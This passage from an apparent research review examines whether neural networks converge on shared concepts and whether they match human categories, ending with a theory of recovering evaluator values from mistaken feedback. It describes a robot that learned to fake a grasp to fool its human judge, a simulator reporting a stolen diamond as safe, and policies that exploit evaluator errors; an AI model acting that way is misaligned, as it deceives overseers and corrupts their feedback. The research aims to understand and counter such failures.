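where dᴬ and dᴮ are its rescaled lengths in the two networks, and a smaller τ demands closer agreement. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. At this setting, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. Some fall is inevitable with a stricter test, but the tendency of more capable models to agree more also weakened. On this evidence, the main difference is between shared relations and shared distances, whether local or global.

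Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied to both studies in October in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the links that two trees shared were between nearest neighbours, so the tree measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap with k = 1. In the example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the networks' trees connect the three pairs differently. In real models, the remaining shared links were more numerous than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they became more common as models got larger.

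Their objection to the earlier study is about its calibration. The CKA that two layers reach by chance depends on how many independent directions their activity varies in, so it differs from layer to layer. The threshold c is set by the layers where chance agreement is highest, even if the real agreement is in other layers. To use invented numbers, suppose a small model scores 0.40 against a threshold of 0.20, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40. Their calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the large model appears to agree less, although its best match is closer.

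A similar effect occurred in real models. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correlation between model size and CKA was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after it. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question, which seems right, because their own results are fragile too. Two of the four families had only three model sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. The original 2024 method also limits extreme values before comparing representations. Without that step, the size trend in the middle layer of one family reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survived calibration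 can depend on a technical choice with no obvious connection to concepts.

Shi and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that evaluators should care about geometry. They trained simple networks to compress their inputs and then reconstruct them. Such a network can stretch its internal representation in any direction if its output stage reverses the stretch, so the data don't determine the geometry. Without a penalty on large weights, pairs of training runs failed strict tests of both CKA and neighbour agreement in all 48 cases at every sample size. Adding the penalty made agreement reliable from 4,096 examples. But a linear map can undo a stretch exactly, so translating between these networks would be easy even though their geometries differ.

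### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap also depends on how many inputs there are to choose from. Suppose two networks both place a red car, a blue car, a red van and a blue van close together and far from everything else. One network puts the red car nearest the blue car, and the other puts it nearest the red van. The red car's neighbours are then the same in both networks at k = 3 but different at k = 1. If the collection had contained only one of the other vehicles, that vehicle would have been the red car's nearest neighbour in both networks, and the difference would not have shown up.

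Koepke and colleagues therefore enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between their vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while the overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 on large collections. The overlap between vision and language models was also stable when they set k to 1% of the collection, but this tests only coarse agreement. At a million items, stronger language models no longer tended to agree more with vision models when k was 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

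Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this collapse to the change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a much smaller region in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to test finer distinctions, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. A finer scale separates some networks far more than others. In the October experiments, each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs, by about 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

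To test whether the captions left too much out, Koepke and colleagues used captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. At that length, vision and language models agreed 83–92% as well as two vision models do when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% as well on the ranking of all distances. When the researchers ranked distances only within single categories, such as one breed of dog, the figure rose to 77–85%. This complicates their summary that the networks share coarse structure and differ in the details, because agreement was lowest on the overall arrangement.

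### Translating without a dictionary

A more direct test is to translate one network's internal representations into another's. Researchers have joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a linear map, and the combination can still perform well. In one experiment that Huh and colleagues cite, a single linear map connected a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to answer questions about images. But researchers have to fit the map to examples, so it may learn part of the task itself.

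*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) describes a way to translate one model's text embeddings, which represent whole passages rather than single words, into another's. The researchers had embeddings from both models but knew of no passage that both had represented. They trained a translator so that its output was statistically indistinguishable from the second model's embeddings, and so that translating there and back recovered the original embedding. This worked between models with different designs, sizes and training data, well enough to reveal sensitive information about the underlying documents.

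The result is strong evidence of shared geometry, because the method relies on nothing else. The six things in the table show how the method could have failed. Networks A and B use the same six numbers, so a translator given only the numbers would leave them unchanged and translate A's "cat" as B's "car". Translating back would recover "cat" every time, and no test on the numbers alone would reveal the mistake. The mistake is Putnam's reordering of the objects in the vault, and only an irregular arrangement that both networks share can rule it out.

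Later in 2025, Guy Dar reported that the original procedure was unstable and took a lot of computation, and introduced a method that needs less, using a single linear map to translate. Translation has clearer limits when the models learn from different kinds of data. According to Koepke and colleagues, experiments that match or translate representations across images and text used restricted settings, such as collections with only 100 categories, and their results do not extend to realistic data. Text embedding models all learn from human writing, so translating between them doesn't show that a translator could connect a language model to a system trained on camera footage and motor commands. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly explored whether convergence extends to models that predict the effects of actions, as the SmartVault's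 predictor does.

### Whether one network has a unique list of concepts

All these measures compare whole representations rather than lists of concepts. If researchers cannot agree on one list of concepts for a single network, it is unclear what it would mean for two networks to share the same concepts.

Sparse autoencoders have not produced a complete list of the concepts a network uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same network and data, changing only the random starting point. When two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each were trained on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break down a network's activity rather than as a complete list of what the network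 uses.

In the 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues varied the size of the dictionary. Smaller dictionaries were incomplete, missing information that larger ones contained. The team also trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first, which split many of those features into parts. For example, a feature for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There is therefore no obvious size at which a dictionary is complete and its features are basic.

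But these results could reflect the method more than the network. The alternative is to study neurons, the units that the network itself computes with, which are the same for everyone who examines it. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, revived the neuron approach by showing that researchers can describe a model's computation with as few active neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

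Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate halves. It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. The essay also traces how a neuron comes to detect an odd combination of things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

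The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, and Cammarata concedes that it changes with how one treats weak activity and closely related meanings. The "do it yourself" neuron has an understandable history, but nobody would have chosen its category in advance. An evaluator who knew only the neuron's main job could still misread it.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its output, the neuron has a single, simple meaning, but it groups a piece of software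 with a person. The finding does not rule out such cases, because it concerns unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at the same time.

An evaluator may also be able to ignore most of a model's neuron activity. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the expert layers of one Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Telling a real threat from text that only resembles one would be a harder test than this comparison with random text.

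inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, then asked how the first result changes with size, using 23 open models and the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needed for each word or word fragment fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But because the largest has so many more neurons, it needed about twenty times as many of them. Each neuron might be easy to read while the whole computation becomes steadily harder to follow.

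Unlike sparse autoencoders, neurons therefore give researchers an agreed set of units for one network. But they don't give an agreed explanation of how those units work together. Méloux and colleagues counted tens of thousands of explanations for a tiny network. Listing one network's neurons also doesn't show that another network has the same ones. Huh and colleagues cite a study that found some neurons responding to the same patterns across a range of vision models, but this partial overlap doesn't show that the models share one set of concepts.

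### Why agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Networks can converge on the same concepts for reasons that don't apply to people. They often have similar designs, learn from overlapping internet data, and train on similar prediction tasks. Agreement between networks therefore doesn't show that they share a human evaluator's concepts. For example, two models that sort objects by colour will produce the same groups, but those groups don't show the evaluator which objects are cubes.

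Design alone can have a large effect on how similar networks' representations are. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that models with random weights had more similar representations than trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training reflects shared design and data, not a common model of reality. That goes too far, because a high score in untrained networks mainly shows that the measure can be high without shared learned concepts. It doesn't explain why, in other studies, the match between representations of images and their captions improves with training. But it does mean that a high similarity score needs to be compared with an untrained baseline.

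The comparisons of images with captions offer some indirect evidence about people, since people wrote the Wikipedia captions. If a vision model trained without text groups images in roughly the same way as their captions are grouped, it has probably learned some distinctions that people make. The evidence is strongest for broad categories, but an evaluator usually needs a narrower distinction, such as the one between a diamond and a good replica.

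Agreement between networks also doesn't show what their shared representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection to the Platonic hypothesis, and argues that a stronger version would require examining how networks use their representations in tasks. Predictors trained on the vault's cameras could all agree that a diamond appears on the screen even if it isn't in the vault. Only comparisons with human judgements can show whether people draw the same distinctions as the networks.

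### What would settle the question

Part of the dispute is over measurement, and researchers could resolve that part fairly soon. They would need to choose the layers, the preprocessing and the number of neighbours as a share of the collection before seeing any results, as Shi and colleagues did for some of their tests. They would also need model families with many more than three sizes, and untrained networks for comparison.

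To test whether networks converge because they learn about the same world, researchers would have to vary the data and designs that networks currently share. One group of networks could learn from text, another from video and a third from acting in an environment, with different designs and as little shared data as possible. If agreement on fine distinctions between the groups increased with capability, shared data and design would no longer be a good explanation. If agreement increased only within each group, the convergence would be real but would depend on how a system learns about the world.

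The most informative experiment for an evaluator would test whether individual concepts translate from one network to another. Researchers would choose features that measurably affect one network's behaviour, including features that nobody can name, and look for a simple map to a second network. They would fit the map on ordinary cases and test it on rare ones, then alter each feature and its supposed counterpart to see whether the two networks' behaviour changes in the same way. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, such maps will keep working for most important features as networks become more capable. If the share of features without a counterpart grew instead, even two networks would have an ontology mismatch, and it would be hard to expect a better match between a network and a person.

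## Whether people and networks sort things alike

Researchers need to know how much people agree with each other before comparing a network with them, because no network can match two evaluators who answer the same question differently.

### How far people agree

Languages draw the boundaries between categories in different places. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboy*) and dark blue (*siniy*), while many languages have one word that covers both green and blue. A translator can turn either Russian word into "blue", losing some detail, but has to know the shade to turn "blue" into Russian. The World Color Survey showed 330 colour chips to about 24 speakers of each of 110 unwritten languages. The boundaries between colour words varied across languages, but the categories centred on similar colours far more often than expected by chance.

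Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, used texts instead of participants to compare 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They measured whether a word has the same neighbours in meaning across languages. Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages with related histories or cultures matched better than unrelated ones. The result for natural kinds may not count against the view that the world itself favours certain concepts, because neighbours in texts also reflect what people say about a thing, such as whether they keep rabbits as pets or eat them. Speakers of two languages could differ about that while agreeing on which animals are rabbits.

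People who share a language differ too. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people in the United States about one of ten animals or ten politicians, with questions such as whether a penguin or a whale is more like a finch. Each person answered 36 questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so carelessness explains little of the variation. They then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method that adds a group only if it explains the answers much better. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician, and estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of a common noun exist in the population. Two people picked at random had a 14–70% chance of sharing a version, depending on the animal, and a 13–33% chance for politicians.

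A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied, produced similar numbers. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people were divided on whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues also asked participants to guess how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer. Participants typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%. So an evaluator's confidence that colleagues mean the same thing by "safe" is weak evidence that they do.

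The 50% average agreement between people that Marti and colleagues report is not a usable baseline for the studies below. They give a range of 33% to 62% across concepts and take the average to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But if a share p of people choose one of two options, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so the 33% must measure something other than simple agreement.

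These differences are in what people find similar, and they need not affect how people sort things. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal can still agree on which animals are penguins, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without having the same concepts. Differences matter more in atypical cases. In an older experiment that Marti and colleagues cite, people disagreed more about whether to call something a cup or a bowl when its shape was atypical. Evaluators of AI systems will often face atypical cases, and they cannot look up what counts as "in control" the way birdwatchers can look up a finch in a field guide.

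### The odd one out

Most comparisons of people with networks use an odd-one-out task, in which a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. Shown a lemon, a yellow tennis ball and a cherry, someone who sorts by kind picks the ball, and someone who sorts by colour picks the cherry. From many choices, researchers can work out which properties a participant relies on. The largest collection, for the THINGS object set, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects.

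*Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that people agree with each other on about 67% of THINGS choices, compared with a third for random guessing. This limits how well any model can do, so a model that matches people 60% of the time is only about seven points below human agreement. In a smaller study using words, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), people agreed 75% of the time.

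In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues applied the task to VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. The network can't answer questions, so for each of 20 million sets of three photographs, they found the two that produced the most similar internal activity and counted the third as the network's choice. They then looked for a short list of properties, called dimensions, that would predict the choices. They found 68 dimensions for people's choices and 70 for the network's.

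People and the network had some similar dimensions, such as those for food and for round things. But when two experts rated each dimension without knowing where it came from, most of the human dimensions described what an object is or what it is used for, while the network's more often described how it looks, or mixed the two. Four other networks showed the same visual bias. The bias was weaker but still present in CLIP, which learned from images paired with text.

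The overall correlation between the network's similarities and the human ones was 0.55, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in the human similarities. Dimensions derived from people's choices accounted for about 83%, and noise in those choices limited any model to about 91%. Disagreement between people therefore explains little of the network's shortfall.

The details are more worrying for an evaluator than the correlation. One of the network's dimensions appeared to represent animals, but it was weak for some pictures of animals and strong for some pictures of cages and mesh, presumably because animals are often photographed with them. Mahner and colleagues had already checked what the dimensions meant in three common ways: highlighting the parts of an image that affect a dimension, generating images that maximise it, and changing an object's colour, shape or background. The results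 largely supported people's labels for the dimensions, and only the direct comparison with human choices revealed the differences. The network's choices also often matched people's for different reasons, so matching choices don't show that the network and people use the same categories.

Language models seem to do this task more like people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the 1,854 objects to ChatGPT-3.5 as text descriptions and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as images, and collected 4.7 million choices. Each model's choices gave 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, these dimensions included "animal-related" and "fine-grained pattern", and aligned strongly with those derived from people. The models' dimensions also matched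 activity in brain regions that respond to faces and places. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that accept images were more consistent with people's choices. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical.

This is good evidence that the models can predict how people compare objects, which is unsurprising given how much human writing they were trained on. It is weaker evidence about the categories they use for their own predictions, because a human simulator should do very well at this task whatever its internal categories are.

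*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani et al., 2025) compared language models' internal representations with human categories. It used 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments, in which people had also rated how typical each item was of its category, with a robin, for example, being a more typical bird than a penguin. The models' representations fell into broad groups much like the human categories, but the distance between a model's representation of an item and its representation of the category name only weakly predicted the typicality ratings. That distance may be a poor measure of typicality in a network. If the finding holds, however, a model could classify nearly every listed item correctly and still extend the category to new cases differently from people.

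### What makes a model's choices more human

Generally capable models do not reliably judge similarity as people do. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) compared 77 open models, with up to 42 billion parameters, on 128 of the THINGS objects. Each model answered 35,000 questions of the form "Which item is most similar to a lion: a banjo or a car?" The researchers turned each model's answers into a map of the objects, rotated and rescaled it to fit a map made from human choices, and measured how much of the human map it explained.

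Larger models did better on average (the correlation with size was 0.45), but size made no significant difference once the researchers accounted for other features. The best predictor of a model's score was instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored lower than some open models that do much worse on standard tests of ability. FastText, an older, far smaller system that stores one fixed list of numbers per word, did notably well.

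It is unclear whether instruction tuning changes a model's concepts or only makes the model better at answering the question, because the scores also correlated at 0.68 with a test of following instructions. The fit between maps can't be compared with the 67% figure for people, which measures agreement on individual choices. Models came closest to people on concrete objects and on typical members of a category, and did worse on words with several meanings. A further test on 213 emotion words gave similar results about which features of a model matter.

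*Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* isolates the effect of what a network learns to predict more cleanly, by comparing vision networks with the same design, images and random starting points. Some learned to predict category labels, and others learned to predict a language model's representations. The second group fitted people's similarity judgements better, so the choice of what to predict can affect how closely a network's sorting resembles people's.

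Developers can also train models directly to sort things more as people do. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) started with SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. They fitted a linear map that stretched and rotated its representations to match the human THINGS choices, which raised its accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%. Guessing gives 33.3%, and they put the human limit at 66.7%, so the model went from about a third of the achievable improvement over guessing to about 85%. They then used the adjusted model to label ten million sets of three photographs and trained other vision models on those labels.

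The test of these models used new choices from 473 people, with five people judging each set of three photographs. A "coarse" set showed three things from different categories, a "fine" set three from the same category, and a "boundary" set two from one category and one from another.

| Type of set | Agreement between people | Models before training | Models after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
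| Fine | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Boundary | 89% | 70% to over 90% | Up to 93% |

The models were weakest at coarse comparisons. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background, but placed them near other animals after training. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro did about as well as, or slightly better than, the better vision models before those models were trained, but clearly worse than the trained ones.

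After training, some models score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. This doesn't make them more humanlike than people, because the researchers scored models against the majority choice. If 80% of people choose one object and 10% choose each of the other two, two random people agree 66% of the time, while a model that always gives the most popular answer scores 100%.

The first step is the most relevant to translation. A linear map can reweight what a network already represents but can't add much to it. For everyday objects, then, much of the mismatch was in how heavily the network weighted various properties, and this was fairly simple to correct. The same training could teach a model people's mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is flawed and may vary between individuals and cultures, and that perfect agreement with it may not always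 be desirable.

### Comparing confusions with a human taxonomy

Another approach looks at which things a model confuses. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, start with a taxonomy that people have written down, in which oak, maple and pine come under "tree", for example. They take the probability a model gives to each specific answer and add these up to get a probability for each broader category. They then measure the model's uncertainty at each level by its entropy,

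H = −Σ v log v,

where v is the probability of each category. The "abstraction match" is the average fall in H from one level to the next one up.

Suppose a model gives an image a 60% chance of being an oak, 20% of being a maple and 20% of being a pine. Its uncertainty is about 1.37 bits among the three kinds of tree and zero at the level of "tree", so the taxonomy accounts for all of it. If the model instead gave those percentages to an elephant, a mushroom and a bus, its uncertainty would still be about 1.37 bits at the level of broader categories. It may have grouped the elephant and the mushroom by their grey colour.

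In one case study, Boggust and colleagues examined a small image classifier that was right 67.7% of the time on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes, which its creators arranged in 20 groups of five. For pictures of babies, boys, girls, men and women, merging those five classes into the group "people" removed 74% of the model's uncertainty. Most of its mistakes were more serious than confusion within a group. In nearly half of all cases, the model's probability was concentrated in one class or one group, but these cases contained only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, the probability was spread over at least four separate concepts.

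Some of these mismatches reflect problems with the taxonomy. The model confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which CIFAR-100 puts in different groups because sharks are fish. CIFAR-100 also splits vehicles into two groups with no clear principle, because every group had to have five members. The study compares the model with a written taxonomy rather than with people, so it has no figure for agreement between people. People who saw the same blurred pictures might well confuse sharks with whales too. In another case study, medical experts found that hospital staff had not always followed the World Health Organization's hierarchy when classifying diseases, so an official taxonomy can differ even from the practice of the people who use it.

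In *Unveiling Ontological Commitment in Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2024), Keser, Schwalbe and colleagues group a network's representations of classes into a hierarchy, find the nearest human word for each group, and check the result against an existing ontology. This could show, for instance, that a network separates frogs, cats, dogs and horses by their usual backgrounds rather than by biology.

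Both methods depend on someone choosing a taxonomy that suits the purpose. Confusing a shark with a whale is harmless if the task is to spot large things in the sea. For the SmartVault, a taxonomy based on appearance would group a diamond with a glass replica, so confusing the two would count as good alignment, even though this is the mistake the owners most need to avoid.

### Unfamiliar domains and selected cases

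Almost all of this evidence concerns objects that people can name and photograph. Networks learned about these objects from human captions, labels and text, so they had ample opportunity to pick up human categories. People also agree fairly well on how to sort these objects. But an evaluator may need to ask about a new kind of financial instrument or a molecule that nobody has made. In such cases there are few human judgements to learn from and perhaps no settled human category to match.

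Results are weaker for materials than for everyday objects. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same odd-one-out choice as people 47% of the time when comparing 32 examples of materials, against 33% by chance. People may also agree less with each other about materials than about objects, which could explain part of the gap. *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text* (Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions by 18 vision-language models with those of more than 2,000 people. These models have no experience of acting in a scene with a body, so they were used to test whether pictures and text are enough to teach human scene understanding.

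Optimisation creates a different problem, even in a familiar domain. The studies mostly draw their questions at random or from a balanced list, so their scores describe average cases. A system that searches for the safest plan by its own categories selects an extreme case. Suppose it considers a million plans, and its verdicts match those of fully informed people on all but 1,000 of them. If it rates even one dangerous plan in that group above every safe plan, it will choose that plan every time, despite the 99.9% agreement.

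Researchers have seen a mild version of this effect. Mahner and colleagues searched for sets of three objects on which people and the network differed most, and found clear disagreements driven by different properties. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their models on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify but people handle better. Training on human-like similarity raised every model's accuracy, by up to 9.5 percentage points. For the model that gained most, this was a 1.6-fold increase, which implies that its accuracy rose from roughly 16% to 25% and that it still misclassified about three quarters of the images.

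### What would settle the question

Researchers could start by measuring how much people agree on the concepts evaluators use. They would write several hundred scenarios, such as ones about whether people remain in control of an automated power grid, and ask many people to judge each one twice. As in the study of animals and politicians, the repeated answers would let researchers separate carelessness from real differences between people. Participants would need all the relevant facts, since otherwise researchers would struggle to tell a difference in categories from a difference in knowledge.

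The same scenarios would then go to several models. Researchers would compare both the models' answers and their internal representations with the human judgements, because a model can give human answers without using human categories. They would have to choose in advance which layer to examine. According to *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, the layer that best matches people varies with a network's design, so picking the best one afterwards would overstate the match.

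The decisive step would be for researchers to search for scenarios that one model rates as very safe and show them to people who had not seen the earlier scenarios. They would repeat this with a stronger search each time and include domains new to both the people and the models. If the models continued to differ from people no more than people differ from each other, evaluators would have good reason to believe the categories match in the cases that matter. If disagreement grew as the search got stronger, even though all the participants had the facts, a model's high scores at classifying lions and banjos would be no reason to trust its use of "in control".

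## What feedback reveals when the evaluator's categories are unknown

Developers rarely know exactly which categories an evaluator uses, but they can collect the evaluator's feedback on what a system does. That feedback depends on both the evaluator's values and their beliefs about what happened, and it doesn't separate the two. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose modelling the evaluator's beliefs, including the categories those beliefs use, and work out when developers could recover the evaluator's values from feedback based on mistaken beliefs.

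### A hand in front of a ball

In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents by showing a person two short clips at a time and asking which came closer to the goal. An algorithm looked for the reward function (a rule for scoring behaviour) that best explained the person's choices, and the agent learned to score highly on it. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes another robot that was supposed to pick things up and instead learned to hover its hand between the camera and an object, which looked like a successful grasp to the person judging the clip.

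Lang and Forré's theory describes such cases with three lists of numbers. Let τ be a course of events and o the part of it that the evaluator observes. The feature vector f(τ) records how far each feature the evaluator cares about is really present. The believed features b(o) record how far the evaluator thinks each one is present after seeing o, so an entry of 0.5 can stand for an even chance. The weights w record how much the evaluator values each feature. Multiplying each weight by its feature and adding up the results gives an inner product:

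true value = w · f(τ)

feedback = w · b(o)

The weights are the same in both lines, so the feedback exceeds the true value by w · (b(o) − f(τ)). Suppose the object is a ball and the only feature is "the robot is gripping the ball", with a weight of 10. When the hand hovers in front of the ball, the feature is actually 0 but the evaluator believes it is 1, so the true value is 0 and the feedback is 10. A mistake about a feature with no weight, such as the ball's colour, would not change the feedback.

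People in the 2017 experiments chose between clips rather than scoring them. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(F₂ − F₁)), where F₁ and F₂ are the feedback values of the two clips. A person therefore prefers a clip whose feedback value is one point higher about 73% of the time. With enough choices, developers can work out the difference in feedback value between any two clips, which is all they need to rank them.

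Training on this feedback tends to favor policies that benefit from the evaluator's mistakes. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post by Lang about an earlier paper, reports a proof that people overestimate a policy with the best possible feedback more, or underestimate it less, than a truly optimal policy. This is because its feedback is at least as high as the optimal policy's, while its true value is no higher.

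OpenAI corrected people's beliefs about the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped them judge depth. Lang and Forré's approach would leave the evaluator mistaken and instead correct how the feedback is interpreted. If developers know that people mistake this view of the hand for a grip, they can attribute the 10 points to gripping the ball and give the hovering hand none.

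### Two sets of values that fit the same feedback

Even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to identify what the evaluator values. Suppose there are two features, "the robot is gripping the ball" and "the robot looks as if it is gripping the ball", and the developers don't know how much weight the evaluator gives to each. The two candidate weightings are (10, 0), which counts only a real grip, and (0, 10), which counts only the appearance of one.

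| Case | Features (grip, appearance) | Score with weights (10, 0) | Score with weights (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing grip, as the evaluator believes it to be | (1, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| Obvious miss, as the evaluator believes it to be | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Apparent grip with an odd shadow, as the evaluator believes it to be | (0.5, 1) | 5 | 10 |
| Faked grip, as it really is | (0, 1) | 0 | 10 |

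If the evaluator sees only convincing grips and obvious misses, the feedback is 10 and 0 under either set of weights. The choice of weights matters for a faked grip, which the two sets score differently, but more feedback of the same kind won't distinguish them. A reward function that used the second set would reward fooling the camera, much as a human simulator reports a stolen diamond as safe.

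Let d be the difference between two sets of weights. Both sets predict the same feedback if d · b(o) = 0 for every observation o. The remaining ambiguity is the set of differences in true value, d · f(τ), that such a d can produce. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when there is no such ambiguity, meaning that every change of weights that leaves all the feedback unchanged also leaves all the true values unchanged. If the weights could be any numbers, completeness means that the actual feature vector of every possible course of events is a linear combination of believed feature vectors.

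For example, the odd shadow makes the evaluator give a real grip only a 50% chance. If the feedback is then 5, only the first set of weights fits. Developers can also work out the value of the faked grip without finding the weights. Its feature vector, (0, 1), is twice (0.5, 1) minus (1, 1), so its value must be 2 × 5 − 10 = 0. Feedback given while the evaluator is unsure therefore determines the value of an event that the evaluator has never recognised.

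This calculation amplifies errors in the feedback when the evaluator's doubts are slight. If the shadow only lowers the evaluator's confidence to 99%, developers have to calculate the value of the fake by multiplying the feedback for the shadow by 100 and subtracting 99 times the feedback for a convincing grip. An error of 0.1 points in the feedback for the shadow then becomes an error of 10 points in the value of the fake, as large as the difference between a grip and a miss. Completeness assumes unlimited, exact feedback, which developers never have.

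### Standing in for an unknown ontology

So far the developers have known which features the evaluator uses. With an ontology mismatch they don't, and Lang and Forré relax the requirement with an idea they call covering. Developers build a richer model with its own feature vector f̂(τ) and its own believed features b̂(o). It can stand in for the evaluator's model if some linear map T, which may only add up multiples of features, satisfies

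T f̂(τ) = f(τ) for every course of events, and

T b̂(o) = b(o) for every observation.

The first condition is that T translates the richer model's features into the evaluator's. The second is that the same T turns the beliefs the richer model attributes to the evaluator into the evaluator's actual beliefs.

In the example of the eight objects on the table, the richer model has features for red cubes, blue cubes, red balls and blue balls, while the evaluator has only "cube" and "ball". T adds the two cube features together and the two ball features together. If poor light leaves the evaluator 70% sure that an object is a cube, the richer model's figures for red cube and blue cube must add up to 70%, but the split between them doesn't matter. A model that sorted by colour alone could not cover this evaluator.

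Developers don't need to find T. If the evaluator gives cubes a weight of 3, then giving red cubes and blue cubes a weight of 3 each reproduces both the evaluator's feedback and the true values. The richer model therefore has at least one correct set of weights, whatever the evaluator's weights are. If the richer model is also complete, every set of weights that fits the feedback gives the same true values, so developers can use any of them.

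This is less demanding than building the reporter that Christiano and colleagues wanted. Nobody has to label the features or state the translation, only to be confident that one exists. But the theory doesn't explain what the features mean, so developers could learn from it that an evaluator would dislike a plan, but not why.

### A hand and a button seen from below

A richer model covers more evaluators but has more weights to determine from the feedback. To illustrate covering, Lang and Forré use a hand and a button in a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees from below. In a version of this example, suppose that the evaluator can see which column each object is in but not its height, and that the hand presses the button when both are in the same cell.

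The hand and the button can each be in any of four cells, which makes 16 arrangements. A cautious developer gives each arrangement its own feature. This model covers an evaluator who cares only about whether the hand presses the button, because T can add the four pressing arrangements into "pressed" and the other twelve into "not pressed".

Suppose the evaluator treats the unseen heights as equally likely. If both objects are in the same column, there is an even chance that the hand is on the button. An evaluator who gives 1 point for pressing and nothing otherwise would therefore give feedback of 0.5 when the columns match and 0 when they don't. But the four possible views give only four equations for 16 unknown weights. An evaluator who gave 2 points for pressing in the top row and none for pressing in the bottom row would give the same feedback.

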